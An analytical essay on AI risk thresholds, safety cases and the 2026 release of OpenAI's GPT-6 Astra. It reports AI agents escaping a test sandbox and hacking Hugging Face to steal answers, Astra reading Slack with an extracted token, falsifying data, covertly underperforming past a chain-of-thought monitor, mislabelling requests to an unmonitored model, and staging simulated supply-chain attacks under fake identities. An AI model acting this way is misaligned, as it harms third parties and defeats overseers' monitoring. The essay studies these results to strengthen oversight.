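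### Why a 90% refusal rate isn't a 90% cut in risk

Developers can't measure a reduction in risk directly, so they measure things like how often a model refuses dangerous requests. If Birch refuses 90% of them, its developer may be tempted to treat that as a 90% cut in risk, which would be enough to pass.

But an attacker can try again. If each attempt independently has a 10% chance of success, at least one of five attempts will succeed 41% of the time (1 − 0.9⁵). An unprotected Birch would certainly have answered, so the refusals cut the attacker's chance of getting an answer by 59%. If the added risk falls by the same proportion, the total is about 2.6%, far above the ceiling. To cut the chance by 87.5% against someone who tries five times, Birch would have to refuse about 97.4% of dangerous requests.

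A refusal rate can also understate the protection. An attacker who needs answers to three separate questions, with five tries at each, would get all three about 7% of the time. Banning the account after the second attempt would reduce the chance further. But real attempts aren't independent, because someone who finds a trick that works can use it for the other questions too. So to estimate risk from the refusal rate, the developer needs to know what an attacker would have to obtain and how many tries they would get.

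### Setting the required protection in advance

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes doing most of this work before the final training run. A developer first sets a risk tolerance, the paper's term for a risk threshold. It then chooses pairs of indicators. In each pair, a key risk indicator measures danger, for example by the model's score on a set of tasks, and a key control indicator measures how well the mitigations work. If the risk indicator reaches a certain level, the control indicator must reach a corresponding level. If it can't, the developer must stop development until it can.

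For a fixed tolerance, a more dangerous model needs stronger mitigations. With Birch's ceiling of 1.5%, and a 1% risk without the model, the requirements would be:

| Yearly risk with the unmitigated model | Cut in added risk needed | Total risk after an 80% cut | Total risk after a 95% cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 75% | 1.4% | 1.1% |
| 5% | 87.5% | 1.8% | 1.2% |
| 9% | 93.75% | 2.6% | 1.4% |
| 11% | 95% | 3.0% | 1.5% |

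If the best available mitigations remove 95% of the added risk, the developer has to stop once the unmitigated risk goes above 11%. Campos and colleagues point out that few mitigations exist for the worst risks, so in practice a developer mainly has to limit what its models can do.

The hardest part is connecting a test score to a probability. Campos and colleagues recommend dividing each possible attack into steps and estimating the chance of each, as engineers do for nuclear plants and aircraft. For cyberattacks, a developer could ask experts, over several rounds of surveys, which tasks a model would have to complete to raise a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large American company by ten percentage points. The developer could then use those tasks as its test. It would learn more about risk from the result than from an ordinary benchmark score, but the result would still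 depend on experts' guesses about how criminals would use the model.

The proposal by Campos and colleagues is more similar than it looks to that of Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, who would base release decisions mainly on capability thresholds. Both proposals let the developer do the difficult estimating early and then rely on things it can measure. But a capability threshold alone doesn't determine how good the mitigations must be, and Campos and colleagues would have the developer decide that in advance too.

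Few developers had done this by 2025. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risks, compared five companies' 2025 frameworks and found that the frameworks described most thresholds in words. For example, Anthropic at the time required its safeguards to make a model robust to "persistent attempts" at misuse, but did not specify how often an attempt could succeed.

### Safety cases

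Besides test results, the developer needs an argument for why the model is safe enough. A safety case sets out this argument in a form that others can check. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), Feakins, Habli and Morgan treat the argument as specific to a given context, so a convincing case for offering Alder as a hosted service wouldn't cover publishing its weights.

The safety case for Alder might start with the claim that releasing the model as a hosted service adds at most one in 100,000 to the yearly chance of a mass-casualty biological attack. To support this, the developer would argue that users can't get enough help from Alder to build a weapon, that thieves are very unlikely to obtain the weights, and that Alder won't help an attacker on its own initiative. Each of these claims would need its own evidence. For the claim about users, the developer might cite the red team's results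 and how quickly staff ban suspicious accounts.

A reviewer can then look for the weakest step. For example, the red team may have only typed questions in English, while customers can also upload scientific papers in any language. Even if the red team's results are accurate, they don't support the claim about users until someone tests uploaded papers and other languages. A checklist would only require the developer to run certain tests, while a safety case also requires it to explain why passing them makes Alder safe enough.

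A developer has to decide what "safe enough" means. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses the phrase to mean that a system doesn't pose unacceptable risk, so someone still has to choose what level of risk is acceptable. The people who write a safety case usually want it to succeed, so they may look harder for evidence that supports it than for evidence against it. A reviewer whose job is to find faults can help counter this.

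OpenAI wants to use such arguments during training as well. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because AI models become more complex in unexpected ways as they grow more capable, which makes it hard to match the rigour of safety cases in aviation or nuclear power.

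OpenAI's early guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of incidents. According to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, they include recording dissent, partly through "pre-mortems", in which staff imagine that a project has failed and explain why. They also include a full account of the remaining risks, the ability to pause a run or roll back to an earlier version, and approval by the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. If each of these three can block a run, training would face more internal vetoes than a release does under the Preparedness Framework.

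thezvi would add the board and members of the technical staff to the people who must approve. He thinks the full list would be a great improvement on current practice, but not a sufficient safety case for a highly advanced system. He also worries about the habit of listing risks. A list can look complete even when it omits a danger that nobody has thought of, and a more capable model is more likely to find one.

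The Indian Express noted that the proposed guidelines covered only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment. By 18 November, OpenAI was describing safety cases as one of its new processes, alongside its safety reviews before internal and external deployment. It said that its decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board's safety committee. The 2025 framework required the group to review every covered deployment. The newer wording doesn't commit OpenAI to that review, though it may just be loosely written.

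### No number, and an interested judge

The main objection to OpenAI's procedure is that its standard is not numerical and that OpenAI, which gains from a release, decides whether the model meets it. When OpenAI introduced version 2 of the framework, it promised "stronger requirements" for what it means to "sufficiently minimize" a risk, but it still set no level of risk at which safeguards would be sufficient. After Astra, OpenAI also promised to slow or stop systems it "cannot sufficiently safeguard" when going ahead would pose an unacceptable risk, but this promise is equally hard to check.

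A developer that hasn't published a ceiling could call either 1.2% or 1.8% low enough for Birch. If it had published a ceiling of 1.5%, anyone who accepted the 1.8% estimate could see that Birch had failed. Campos and colleagues argue that every developer has a risk tolerance anyway, because its choice of mitigations implies one, but most outsiders can't tell what it is. They warn that if the tolerance stays implicit, risk can keep growing as models improve. For example, if Birch's successors raised the unmitigated risk from 5% to 21% while the mitigations still removed 95% of the added risk, the total would rise from 1.2% to 2%, and the developer could still truthfully say that its mitigations were as effective as before.

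Developers face pressure to release. The News' *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* describes the departure of David Robinson, who had written the safety reports for twelve OpenAI launches. In October 2026 he wrote that the company's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety practices. Robinson is only one former employee, but he knew how the company prepared its reports. He blamed the culture more than a lack of rules, so he might not expect a number to help much.

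The people who accept a model's residual risk also know what a delay would cost the company. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as a reason for common standards. Still, OpenAI did pause, and it later held back GPT-6.1 Astra, so commercial pressure doesn't always determine the decision.

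One defence of leaving out the number is that including it would create false precision. Nobody can reliably distinguish a yearly risk of 1.5% from one of 1.8%, and a company could use an exact figure to hide a weak argument. xAI's August 2025 framework shows the problem. According to the Future of Life Institute, xAI aimed for its models to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, but didn't connect that limit to a particular attack or safeguard. If a model answered one in 20, and each attempt were independent, someone who tried five times would have a 23% chance of getting at least one answer. An auditor could easily check whether a model met the limit without learning how dangerous the model was.

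Campos and colleagues accept that fully quantifying risk is difficult for now. They suggest describing the harm in words and putting a number only on its probability, for example a yearly chance of no more than 10% that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. A developer worried about false precision should use wide ranges and leave a margin for error, but it should still set a ceiling. A developer that releases Birch has already judged the model's risk acceptable. If it thinks the risk is between 0.5% and 4%, it can publish that range and explain why it would accept even 4%.

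Another defence is that outsiders test OpenAI's models. Under the framework, OpenAI brings in outside testers when it thinks a deployment warrants them and suitable testing is available. Its November 2026 agreements with Apollo Research and three other evaluators go further by letting them examine unfinished models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on the assessment. thezvi considers the evaluators credible choices, but says the arrangement falls short of chief executive Sam Altman's pledge to give embedded evaluators the same access as employees.

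The agreement also limits what Apollo can publish. Apollo can't report what it learned from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it affects its conclusions, which is useful because readers will at least know that something is missing.

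Outside testing can show whether the developer's claim that its mitigations remove 80% to 95% of the added risk is too optimistic. But even a fully independent tester can't use test results to decide whether the ceiling should be 1.5% or 0.5%. That depends on how much risk people are willing to accept, and the people at risk include many who will never use the model.

The board is a stronger check because it can reverse the decision. The OpenAI Foundation board's safety committee can also demand information from the company's leaders. But the framework doesn't require the board to approve a release beforehand. If the board reversed the release of a hosted Alder after a week, OpenAI could withdraw the model, but anyone who had already obtained dangerous instructions would still have them. Requiring the board's approval before the first release over each threshold would make its power more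 useful, and shouldn't cause much delay because such releases are rare.

OpenAI's employees provide another check. They can report suspected violations and ask for a summary of the test results and the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, though OpenAI may withhold highly sensitive information. A chief executive who ignored the group's advice would therefore find it hard to hide that from employees. Campos and colleagues would give every developer an independent audit function that could challenge the developer's decisions and would be protected from pressure by coworkers.

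These checks make it harder to release a model based on a bad estimate, but the company still chooses how much risk to accept. Campos and colleagues think regulators should ideally make that choice through a democratic process, as they do in aviation. Until then, they want each developer to consult the public and then publish how much risk it will accept. According to thezvi, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a joint standards body for early 2027. A shared limit on risk would put each company at less of a disadvantage for being cautious, but the companies would still benefit from setting that limit high.

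### May a developer weigh the benefits?

Under OpenAI's framework, the Safety Advisory Group considers a model's capabilities, the risks in the threat model, the effectiveness of the safeguards and the risk from other companies' models. The list doesn't include benefits, so the group has no stated basis for counting the possibility that Alder could help develop a vaccine as a reason to call its safeguards sufficient. But the chief executive only has to be "informed by" the group's advice, and the framework doesn't forbid the chief executive to weigh benefits when accepting the residual risk. Google openly considers benefits in some decisions, including whether to publish a model's weights.

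A developer can reasonably consider benefits when setting the ceiling. People accept some risk from aircraft and power stations because they value travel and electricity, and they might accept more risk from an AI model that cures diseases than from one that writes advertisements. Campos and colleagues suggest that a developer could use cost-benefit analysis to justify a risk tolerance that departs significantly from other industries' norms. But if Birch's developer considered a new vaccine when choosing a ceiling of 1.5%, it can't fairly cite the vaccine again to excuse a risk of 1.8%, because that would count the benefit twice.

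Some benefits belong in the risk estimate itself because they reduce the same kind of harm. Suppose the danger from Birch is cyberattacks, and defenders who use it to repair software would lower the 1% risk from other sources to 0.8%. If the mitigations remove 80% of the four percentage points that Birch adds, the total is 1.6%. That is lower than the 1.8% it would be without the repairs, but still above the ceiling. The developer would also need evidence that defenders would make those repairs before attackers found the same flaws.

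## What happened when models over a threshold came up for release?

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, two days after classifying it as Critical for cyberattacks. Astra was the first model the company had put at that level, and OpenAI had first suspected it belonged there less than a month earlier. Much of the evidence is in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a public report on the model's abilities and safeguards, and some of it counts against the release.

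### The break-in at Hugging Face

The argument about Critical capabilities began with two other models. In July, OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test on GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had just released, and a more capable, unreleased model. *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the models escaped from a locked-down test environment through a "zero-day", a flaw unknown to the software's makers, then reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test.

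OpenAI's technical report on the incident dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. METR investigated independently and found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to understand how the scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers.

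OpenAI later concluded from its own tests that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attack. If so, the agents must have been working without at least some of those safeguards.

OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High for cyberattacks, and several critics thought July's events justified the higher rating, Critical. OpenAI defines a model as Critical if it meets either of two criteria. The first is the ability to find zero-days "of all severity levels" in many well-protected critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. The second is the ability to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal.

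Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Nolan that the unreleased model seemed to meet the definition. Tyler Johnson, who founded a watchdog group called the Midas Project, thought so too, because the models had worked alone over a weekend, tried different ways to get in and combined several zero-days. But he thought this could be disputed, because it was unclear whether those flaws covered every level of severity.

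That doubt affects only the first part of the definition. The second part has no severity requirement, and the July attack fits it fairly well, because nobody told the agents to break into Hugging Face or how to do it. Reasonable people could disagree about whether Hugging Face was well protected and whether the attack was new in kind.

OpenAI didn't answer Nolan's questions about the rating. A spokesperson said the company was carrying out a thorough review and would publish what it learned. On 7 August OpenAI said it had assessed its previous models, including Sol, as High, and on 1 September it called Astra the first model it was designating as Critical. OpenAI didn't explain in either statement why the unreleased model fell short.

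If the critics are right, OpenAI should have halted that model's development in July. OpenAI says it did pause its most capable models in research clusters immediately after the incident, wherever a run could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It then reviewed the paused jobs one at a time to decide which could safely resume. So the rating would have mattered most for the work that OpenAI allowed to restart before it had decided what a Critical model needed.

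### From suspicion to release

Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face attack, but by August it was the model that worried OpenAI most. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official as saying that OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration that it planned to delay the release. OpenAI's own announcements give the following sequence.

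| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | What it published about safeguards for a Critical model |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Said it could not rule out Critical, and paused work on Astra that fell short of new security controls | A list of controls, including isolated test environments, encrypted weights and monitoring of every use of Astra as an agent |
| 18 August | Reported a two-week pause in some training, with its largest planned run still on hold | Rules for isolating and monitoring research, and a promise to "evolve" the Preparedness Framework |
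| 28 August | Restarted the large run | A later statement that new safety and security requirements were in place first |
| 1 September | Classified Astra as Critical and declared its safeguards sufficient | The two dangers that safeguards must cover, and some test results |
| 3 September | Released Astra | The system card, with a public summary of the internal Safeguards Report |

OpenAI's framework required it to halt development at Critical until it had specified a Critical standard, but its response in August was closer to a slowdown. It paused work that didn't meet the new controls and continued some training and evaluation of Astra that did. The two-week pause covered reinforcement learning on the latest models that OpenAI intended to deploy, and afterwards the company carried on with smaller runs.

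Whether this broke the rule depends on when Astra reached Critical. If it reached it on 1 September, there was nothing to halt, because OpenAI declared the safeguards sufficient in the same announcement. If it reached it on 7 August, a partial pause was not enough, unless the list of controls from that day counts as the standard. The earlier date seems the better reading. OpenAI treats Astra as High for biological weapons as a precaution, though it accepts that laboratory studies might later show the rating was too severe. It would be odd not to apply the same caution at Critical, where a mistake could do more harm.

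OpenAI can reply that the framework requires it to specify a standard but not to publish one. Its Safeguards Report contains details that would help attackers, so the internal standard may be more exact than the public one. The public version is quite general. On 1 September OpenAI said its safeguards must "robustly prevent" attackers from using Astra for serious cyberattacks, and must "rapidly detect and contain" harmful actions the model takes by itself. These aims are sensible but don't include a level of performance at which the safeguards would count as failing.

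OpenAI then concluded that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, the test its framework sets for High. In 2025, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had complained that this phrase would fit any dangerous level of capability. About sixteen months later, OpenAI used it for a Critical model. The safeguards had improved a great deal, but outsiders still couldn't tell how much better they had to be for a Critical model than for a High one.

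Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reports that OpenAI saw its new measures as part of a general tightening as models become more capable, not just as a reaction to the break-in. But the rewritten framework wasn't ready for the release. The system card uses version 2's definition of Critical and refers to "our current Preparedness Framework". OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a revised version since, although its new safety cases go beyond version 2.

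Critics who say OpenAI ignored its framework overstate their case. The definition of Critical is vague enough that OpenAI could have kept rating Astra as High, but it announced at once that it suspected the model was Critical, delayed its work at considerable cost and had outsiders test the model. A stronger complaint is that OpenAI wrote the Critical standard and passed its own model under it within 27 days, when it had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

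### What Astra can do

OpenAI based its decision to call Astra Critical mainly on work that staff watched it do. Its benchmark scores were less reliable. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, in which a model tries to turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks, but the flaws were old enough for Astra to have read about them in training. In one task, it failed with the flaw it had been given and instead used a different one it remembered. OpenAI therefore built another test from 20 serious flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better than Sol on this test and, while taking it, found two flaws that nobody had reported.

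In the more important tests, staff gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and of an operating system, ordinary research tools and up to 64 helper agents. Experts supervised for safety but could not suggest ideas. Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours, but the experts found that this copy lacked some of the official release's protections. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. On the operating system, Astra went from an ordinary user's account to full control in under 12 hours.

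Irregular, a security company that tested Astra for OpenAI, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges based on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI's staff and Irregular may define "hardened" differently. The result also weakens the claim about July, because if an outside tester can't get Astra past the best-protected systems, it is less clear that an earlier model could have met OpenAI's definition.

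### Refusals and restricted access

To release Astra, OpenAI had to show that attackers couldn't easily use these abilities. In its tests of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%, so the share that got through was about four-fifths lower for Astra.

The comparison probably makes Astra look better than it is. OpenAI's system card describes jailbreak tests of this kind in which attacking models wrote the prompts specifically to defeat earlier GPT models, so Sol was bound to do badly. Half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in training, as a partial check on whether Astra had only learned to resist familiar tricks. On the other hand, the tests measure only the model's own refusals, while customers use Astra with classifiers running, including some that monitor its internal activity and can pause an answer while another system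 checks it.

Even so, 8.5% is too high for refusals to be the main protection. Over ten independent attempts, an attacker would have a 59% chance of getting at least one request through, compared with more than 99% with Sol.

OpenAI's second protection was to limit who could use the most dangerous abilities. At launch it offered them to a small group of testers, and it planned to widen access later through Daybreak Blue, a less restricted version of its models for cyber defenders. When testers asked for a proof-of-concept exploit, which shows that a flaw is usable, the default version of Astra completed 2.4% of the tasks and the Daybreak Blue version completed 92%. For authorised red-teaming, the figures were 7.4% and 76.9%.

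These numbers show that the default version declines most work of this kind when someone asks for it openly, but they don't measure how often it would help a person who disguised the request or split it among several accounts. For accounts it considers risky, OpenAI makes the model refuse more kinds of requests and looks at more of their activity together, but OpenAI has to notice those accounts first.

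OpenAI admitted that the restriction would block some legitimate work by businesses and agencies trying to repair their systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The restriction would also limit sales. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI regards cyber defence as a critical source of revenue and a main priority for its new chief revenue officer. OpenAI accepted the restriction anyway, which is some evidence that it took the risk seriously. The same commercial interest will push it to give more customers access, and each expansion will need its own evidence.

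### Would Astra attack without being asked?

Limiting which customers can use the model does little about the danger that appeared in July, when no malicious user was involved. OpenAI therefore tested whether the model would take a similar unauthorized shortcut. It used the hardest problems from ExploitGym, the test the agents had been working on, in which a model has to break into a target and retrieve hidden text. OpenAI planted a second copy of the text in nearby infrastructure that the model had no permission to attack. These decoys, or "honeypots", were easier to break into than the real target but still took substantial effort.

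Without production safeguards, Sol mounted a substantial attack on the decoys in 55.4% of runs, while Astra never did. Astra solved the real problem 1.3% of the time and otherwise failed honestly. OpenAI says it penalises cheating in training but didn't train Astra on decoys like these, so the result is some evidence that its training against cheating generalised.

The result is also narrow, because the test used two planted services and one type of problem. Astra's written reasoning often included speculation about whether the task was deliberately impossible, which may have made it more careful. On 9 September, six days after the release, OpenAI expanded its discussion of these limits and stressed that finding no failures in a test doesn't establish that a model is reliable.

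Other tests did find failures. One tested whether Astra would respect a barrier, such as an "access denied" message, during office work. Astra looked for a way around the barrier in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for Sol. Most of the situations had low stakes, and OpenAI ran them without the other protections in its product.

OpenAI also tried to predict how Astra would behave in everyday use. It took 54,218 past programming tasks from its employees, restored each conversation to the point before the last turn, and had Astra and Sol continue from there. A monitor looked for actions that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to. It flagged 34 for Astra and 73 for Sol. In one case, an employee had asked why a service was sending duplicate notifications, and Astra extracted the service's password token and used it to read Slack messages.

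At that rate, 100,000 tasks would produce about 63 such actions, though outside customers' work differs from that of OpenAI's engineers. Astra also showed signs of test awareness in 9.6% of these tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model showed such signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags, so test awareness expressed in words doesn't explain the improvement.

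Apollo Research, which had three days to test a nearly finished version of Astra, was more cautious. In a simulated research project, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol did so in 36 of 100. But at the highest setting for reasoning effort, Astra mentioned that it might be in a test in about half of Apollo's samples. Because of this and the short testing period, Apollo did not think that low rates of misbehaviour were substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

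### A model that is harder to watch

Astra is harder to monitor than Sol, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of the release, lists this among the most important facts about the launch. It matters because nobody can be certain that Astra will behave well.

OpenAI's monitors read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts. They work best if the model can't easily control what it writes there. Researchers measure this control by giving a model a problem and a strange instruction about its reasoning, such as to alternate capital and small letters. Astra followed such instructions 60.9% of the time when the reasoning was about 1,000 tokens long, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5. When Astra was asked to answer a history question while thinking about anything else, it wrote about sunlight on a desk in its reasoning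 and still gave the right answer.

Astra can also do more than Sol without writing out any reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute found that Astra could solve about half of the competition mathematics problems that take a person 31 minutes this way, while Sol could do the same only for problems that take a person less than four minutes. The Institute warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its result.

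OpenAI then instructed both models to do badly on purpose in a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and both lowered their scores from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told them to avoid detection, a monitor that read only the chain of thought caught nearly every case of deliberate underperformance by Sol but fewer than 11% of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if the model tried to underperform covertly. Because OpenAI uses tests of ability to decide which thresholds a model has crossed, covert underperformance could affect those decisions as well as monitoring.

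These experiments show what Astra can do when ordered to deceive, but give little evidence about whether it would choose to. Monitors also did much better when they could see the model's actions. They caught every attack on the decoys that OpenAI ordered Astra to make, and every attempt to work on a difficult hidden mathematics problem during a programming task. So Astra apparently can't conceal long and complicated plans, but it can sometimes make a harmful action look ordinary. In one simulation, it sent requests to an unmonitored copy of a model and described the change as a permitted test, and the monitor accepted this.

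Researchers told Astra to attack, but they did not tell it to deceive or hide. When they told it that a monitor was reading its reasoning, it wrote much less reasoning, and in some successful attacks it wrote none.

OpenAI answers that alignment is the main protection against a misbehaving model and monitoring is an extra layer. Astra broke fewer restrictions than Sol, so the company was confident in releasing it even though the extra layer had become weaker. But OpenAI measured some of the improvement in alignment in the simulation with 54,218 tasks, where it identified misbehaviour by judging the model's chain of thought. If Astra's reasoning reveals less than Sol's, part of the fall from 73 flags to 34 could come from misbehaviour that the monitor missed. The decoy test doesn't have this problem, because an attack on a decoy is visible whatever the model writes.

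OpenAI says it won't accept a further loss of monitorability "beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to demonstrate alignment. It didn't specify the limit in the system card.

### The British simulation

The strongest evidence against the release came from the UK AI Security Institute, which tested whether Astra would leave a cybersecurity challenge and attack outsiders. The challenge was difficult, earlier attempts had failed, and the internet seemed to be available by accident. Other language models simulated the internet, so no real system was at risk.

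Astra sometimes wrote malicious code and tried to slip it into open-source software that had nothing to do with the challenge. This is called a supply-chain attack, because everyone who uses the software receives the code. Astra invented identities to deceive the developers and made useful contributions first to win their trust. In the version of the results that OpenAI published at the release, Astra behaved this way in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled out internet access more explicitly.

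On 28 September the Institute reported that, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off, Astra completed an attack of this kind in 29.2% of runs and Sol in 6.3%, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). Astra's rate is higher than the earlier 12%. Different instructions could explain the increase, since a change of wording had already cut the rate from 12% to 0.4%.

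On this test, Astra did worse than the model it had clearly beaten on OpenAI's decoys. Both results can be right, because OpenAI tested whether a model would attack infrastructure next to its assigned target, while the Institute tested whether it would attack strangers on the internet. Astra may have learned to respect the first boundary without learning the second. Skill may also explain part of the gap, because the Institute counted completed attacks, and a model that is better at hacking will complete more of the attacks it starts.

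The simulation can't show how often customers would see such behaviour, because they normally use Astra with the classifiers on. Astra also often considered that the environment might be fake, and sometimes pointed to real flaws in the simulation. If it attacks only when it correctly believes that nothing is real, the result is much less worrying. But the Institute notes that in earlier incidents, models from other developers wrongly described real systems as simulated before acting against them. A model's belief that it is in a simulation is therefore a poor safeguard.

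Clear instructions look like an easy and effective mitigation, at least for this behaviour. Astra reasoned about the limits of its task in every run that the Institute examined closely but often went beyond them. It rarely did so when its instructions explicitly banned it, but customers will not always think to include a ban. OpenAI's monitoring can stop an agent that oversteps, but it runs while the agent works, and OpenAI concedes that harm can occur before the monitoring intervenes. For some requests made through OpenAI's API, the system can send an alert but can't link the requests to one another or automatically pause the conversation.

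The evidence for releasing Astra is stronger on misuse than on misalignment. An attacker has to get past Astra's refusals, which clearly improved, as well as the classifiers and the limits on access. Against the model's own misbehaviour, OpenAI relies mostly on alignment and monitoring. The monitoring got weaker, and the only outside comparison in which Astra did worse was about what had gone wrong in July. Customers would otherwise have used Sol, which behaved worse on most of the tests, and that is an argument for the release. But an unwanted attack by Astra would be more likely to succeed than one by Sol.

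OpenAI knew about the 60 of the 499 runs when it released the model, and it published them. Twenty-five days later, the public learned how Sol compared.

### Opus 4, Mythos, Fable and GPT-6.1 Astra

Anthropic faced an easier decision in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4. It applied its stricter ASL-3 protections as a precaution and released the model generally. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 needed those protections, so the model might have been safe enough without them. OpenAI could not count on that with Astra, because its staff had watched the model build the attacks that made it Critical. If Astra's safeguards fail, they will almost certainly expose a dangerous ability.

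In 2026 Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview. It then offered a single model under two names, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which differ in their safeguards and in who can use them. A capability threshold can't explain the different treatment, since the underlying model is the same. OpenAI did something similar with Astra, whose default and Daybreak Blue versions completed very different shares of exploit tasks.

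Restricting access works when the danger comes from the user. A developer can give a hospital's security team a model it would never give to a stranger, because the team has a good use for the dangerous ability and can be held accountable for any abuse. Restrictions are much less effective against danger from the model itself. The agents in July, for example, were working for OpenAI's own researchers, who were about as trustworthy as users can be.

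That may be why OpenAI handled GPT-6.1 Astra differently. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved a public release planned for October because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Such a model could attack a third party even when a trusted customer had given it a harmless task. OpenAI could have limited the model's tools, but much of the value of a model like this comes from letting it work with real systems. OpenAI explained in November that it needed more time, which leaves open the possibility of a later release.

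The three outcomes depended more on whether the developer believed its protections matched the danger than on how capable each model was. OpenAI released a Critical model to the public and then held back its successor, and Anthropic sold one model in two forms. Filters and choosing customers could be enough to address misuse. For the risk of a model overstepping on its own, OpenAI needed confidence in the model's behaviour, which it said it had for GPT-6 Astra but not for GPT-6.1.

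Outsiders can't easily tell where OpenAI drew the line between those two decisions. GPT-6 Astra also went beyond its authorised scope in the British simulation, three weeks before OpenAI shelved its successor. GPT-6.1 may have behaved worse, or OpenAI may have raised its standard after 20 September, when a model in training reached the internet. OpenAI has said that it now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, which would fit the second explanation. To distinguish between the two explanations, an outsider would need both models' results on the same tests and the score OpenAI required of each.

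## Should mitigations count for less when several risks coincide?

OpenAI treated GPT-6 Astra as Critical for cyberattacks and High for biological weapons when it released the model. It was already common by then for a model to cross two thresholds. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes a programming model that the company treated as High in both areas, as it did all three GPT-5.6 models. OpenAI's framework attaches separate safeguards to each threshold, so the company can approve such a model by considering each risk separately.

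A model can pass all of those checks and still be too dangerous, because the remaining risks add up, the protections may share a weakness, and one dangerous ability may help defeat the protection against another.

### Small risks add up

Cedar, a third invented model, crosses the risk thresholds for biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. For each danger, its developer accepts up to a 0.5% yearly risk of severe harm after mitigations. The mitigations reduce each risk to 0.4%, so Cedar is within the limit for all three.

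If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one of these disasters in a year is 1 − 0.996³, or about 1.2%. The developer would have refused to release Cedar if its biological risk alone had been 1.2%, but it accepts the same chance of a comparable disaster when the risk comes from three sources.

The developer may have deliberately accepted a total risk of 1.5% across its three categories. If so, it should publish that total, because otherwise adding a fourth category would raise the permitted risk to 2% without anyone having decided that 2% was acceptable.

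The risks may also be connected. If a single accident would cause all three disasters, the yearly chance of any disaster could be as low as 0.4%, but that accident would be far worse than any one of the disasters alone. The chance of at least one disaster can't exceed the sum of the three risks, 1.2%, so a developer can use that sum as a cautious estimate without knowing how the risks are connected.

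Adding risks together makes sense only if the harms are of similar size. OpenAI's single definition of severe harm for all its categories helps, but it sets only a minimum. OpenAI expects that a Critical biological ability could lead to millions of deaths, while a cyberattack that cost hundreds of billions of dollars might kill nobody. A total that counted these two risks equally would understate the biological danger.

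### Protections that fail together

Suppose Cedar has two layers of protection against each danger, refusals and a classifier, and each layer misses 10% of dangerous requests. If the misses are independent, both layers miss 1% of these requests. But if half of each layer's misses have a cause that also defeats the other layer, both miss about 5.3%.

Suppose each of two layers fails with probability *p*, and a fraction *β* of those failures, which nuclear engineers call the beta factor, are shared. The chance that both layers fail is then approximately *βp* + ((1 − *β*)*p*)². The first term is the probability of a shared failure, and it soon dominates as *β* increases.

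| Share of failures with a common cause | Chance that both layers fail |
|---|---|
| None | 1.0% |
| 10% | 1.8% |
| 25% | 3.1% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| All | 10.0% |

If two layers of mitigation share even a tenth of their failures, the combined failure rate nearly doubles, and if they share all of them, the second layer adds no protection.

This could change the decision about Cedar. Suppose its developer arrived at 0.4% for each danger by assuming that the layers fail independently. If half of the failures are shared and the risk rises in proportion, each residual risk is about 2.1%, and the total is about 6.2%. These figures imply that an unprotected Cedar would have a 40% yearly chance of causing severe harm in each category, which is extremely high, but the same mistake would multiply a smaller risk by the same factor.

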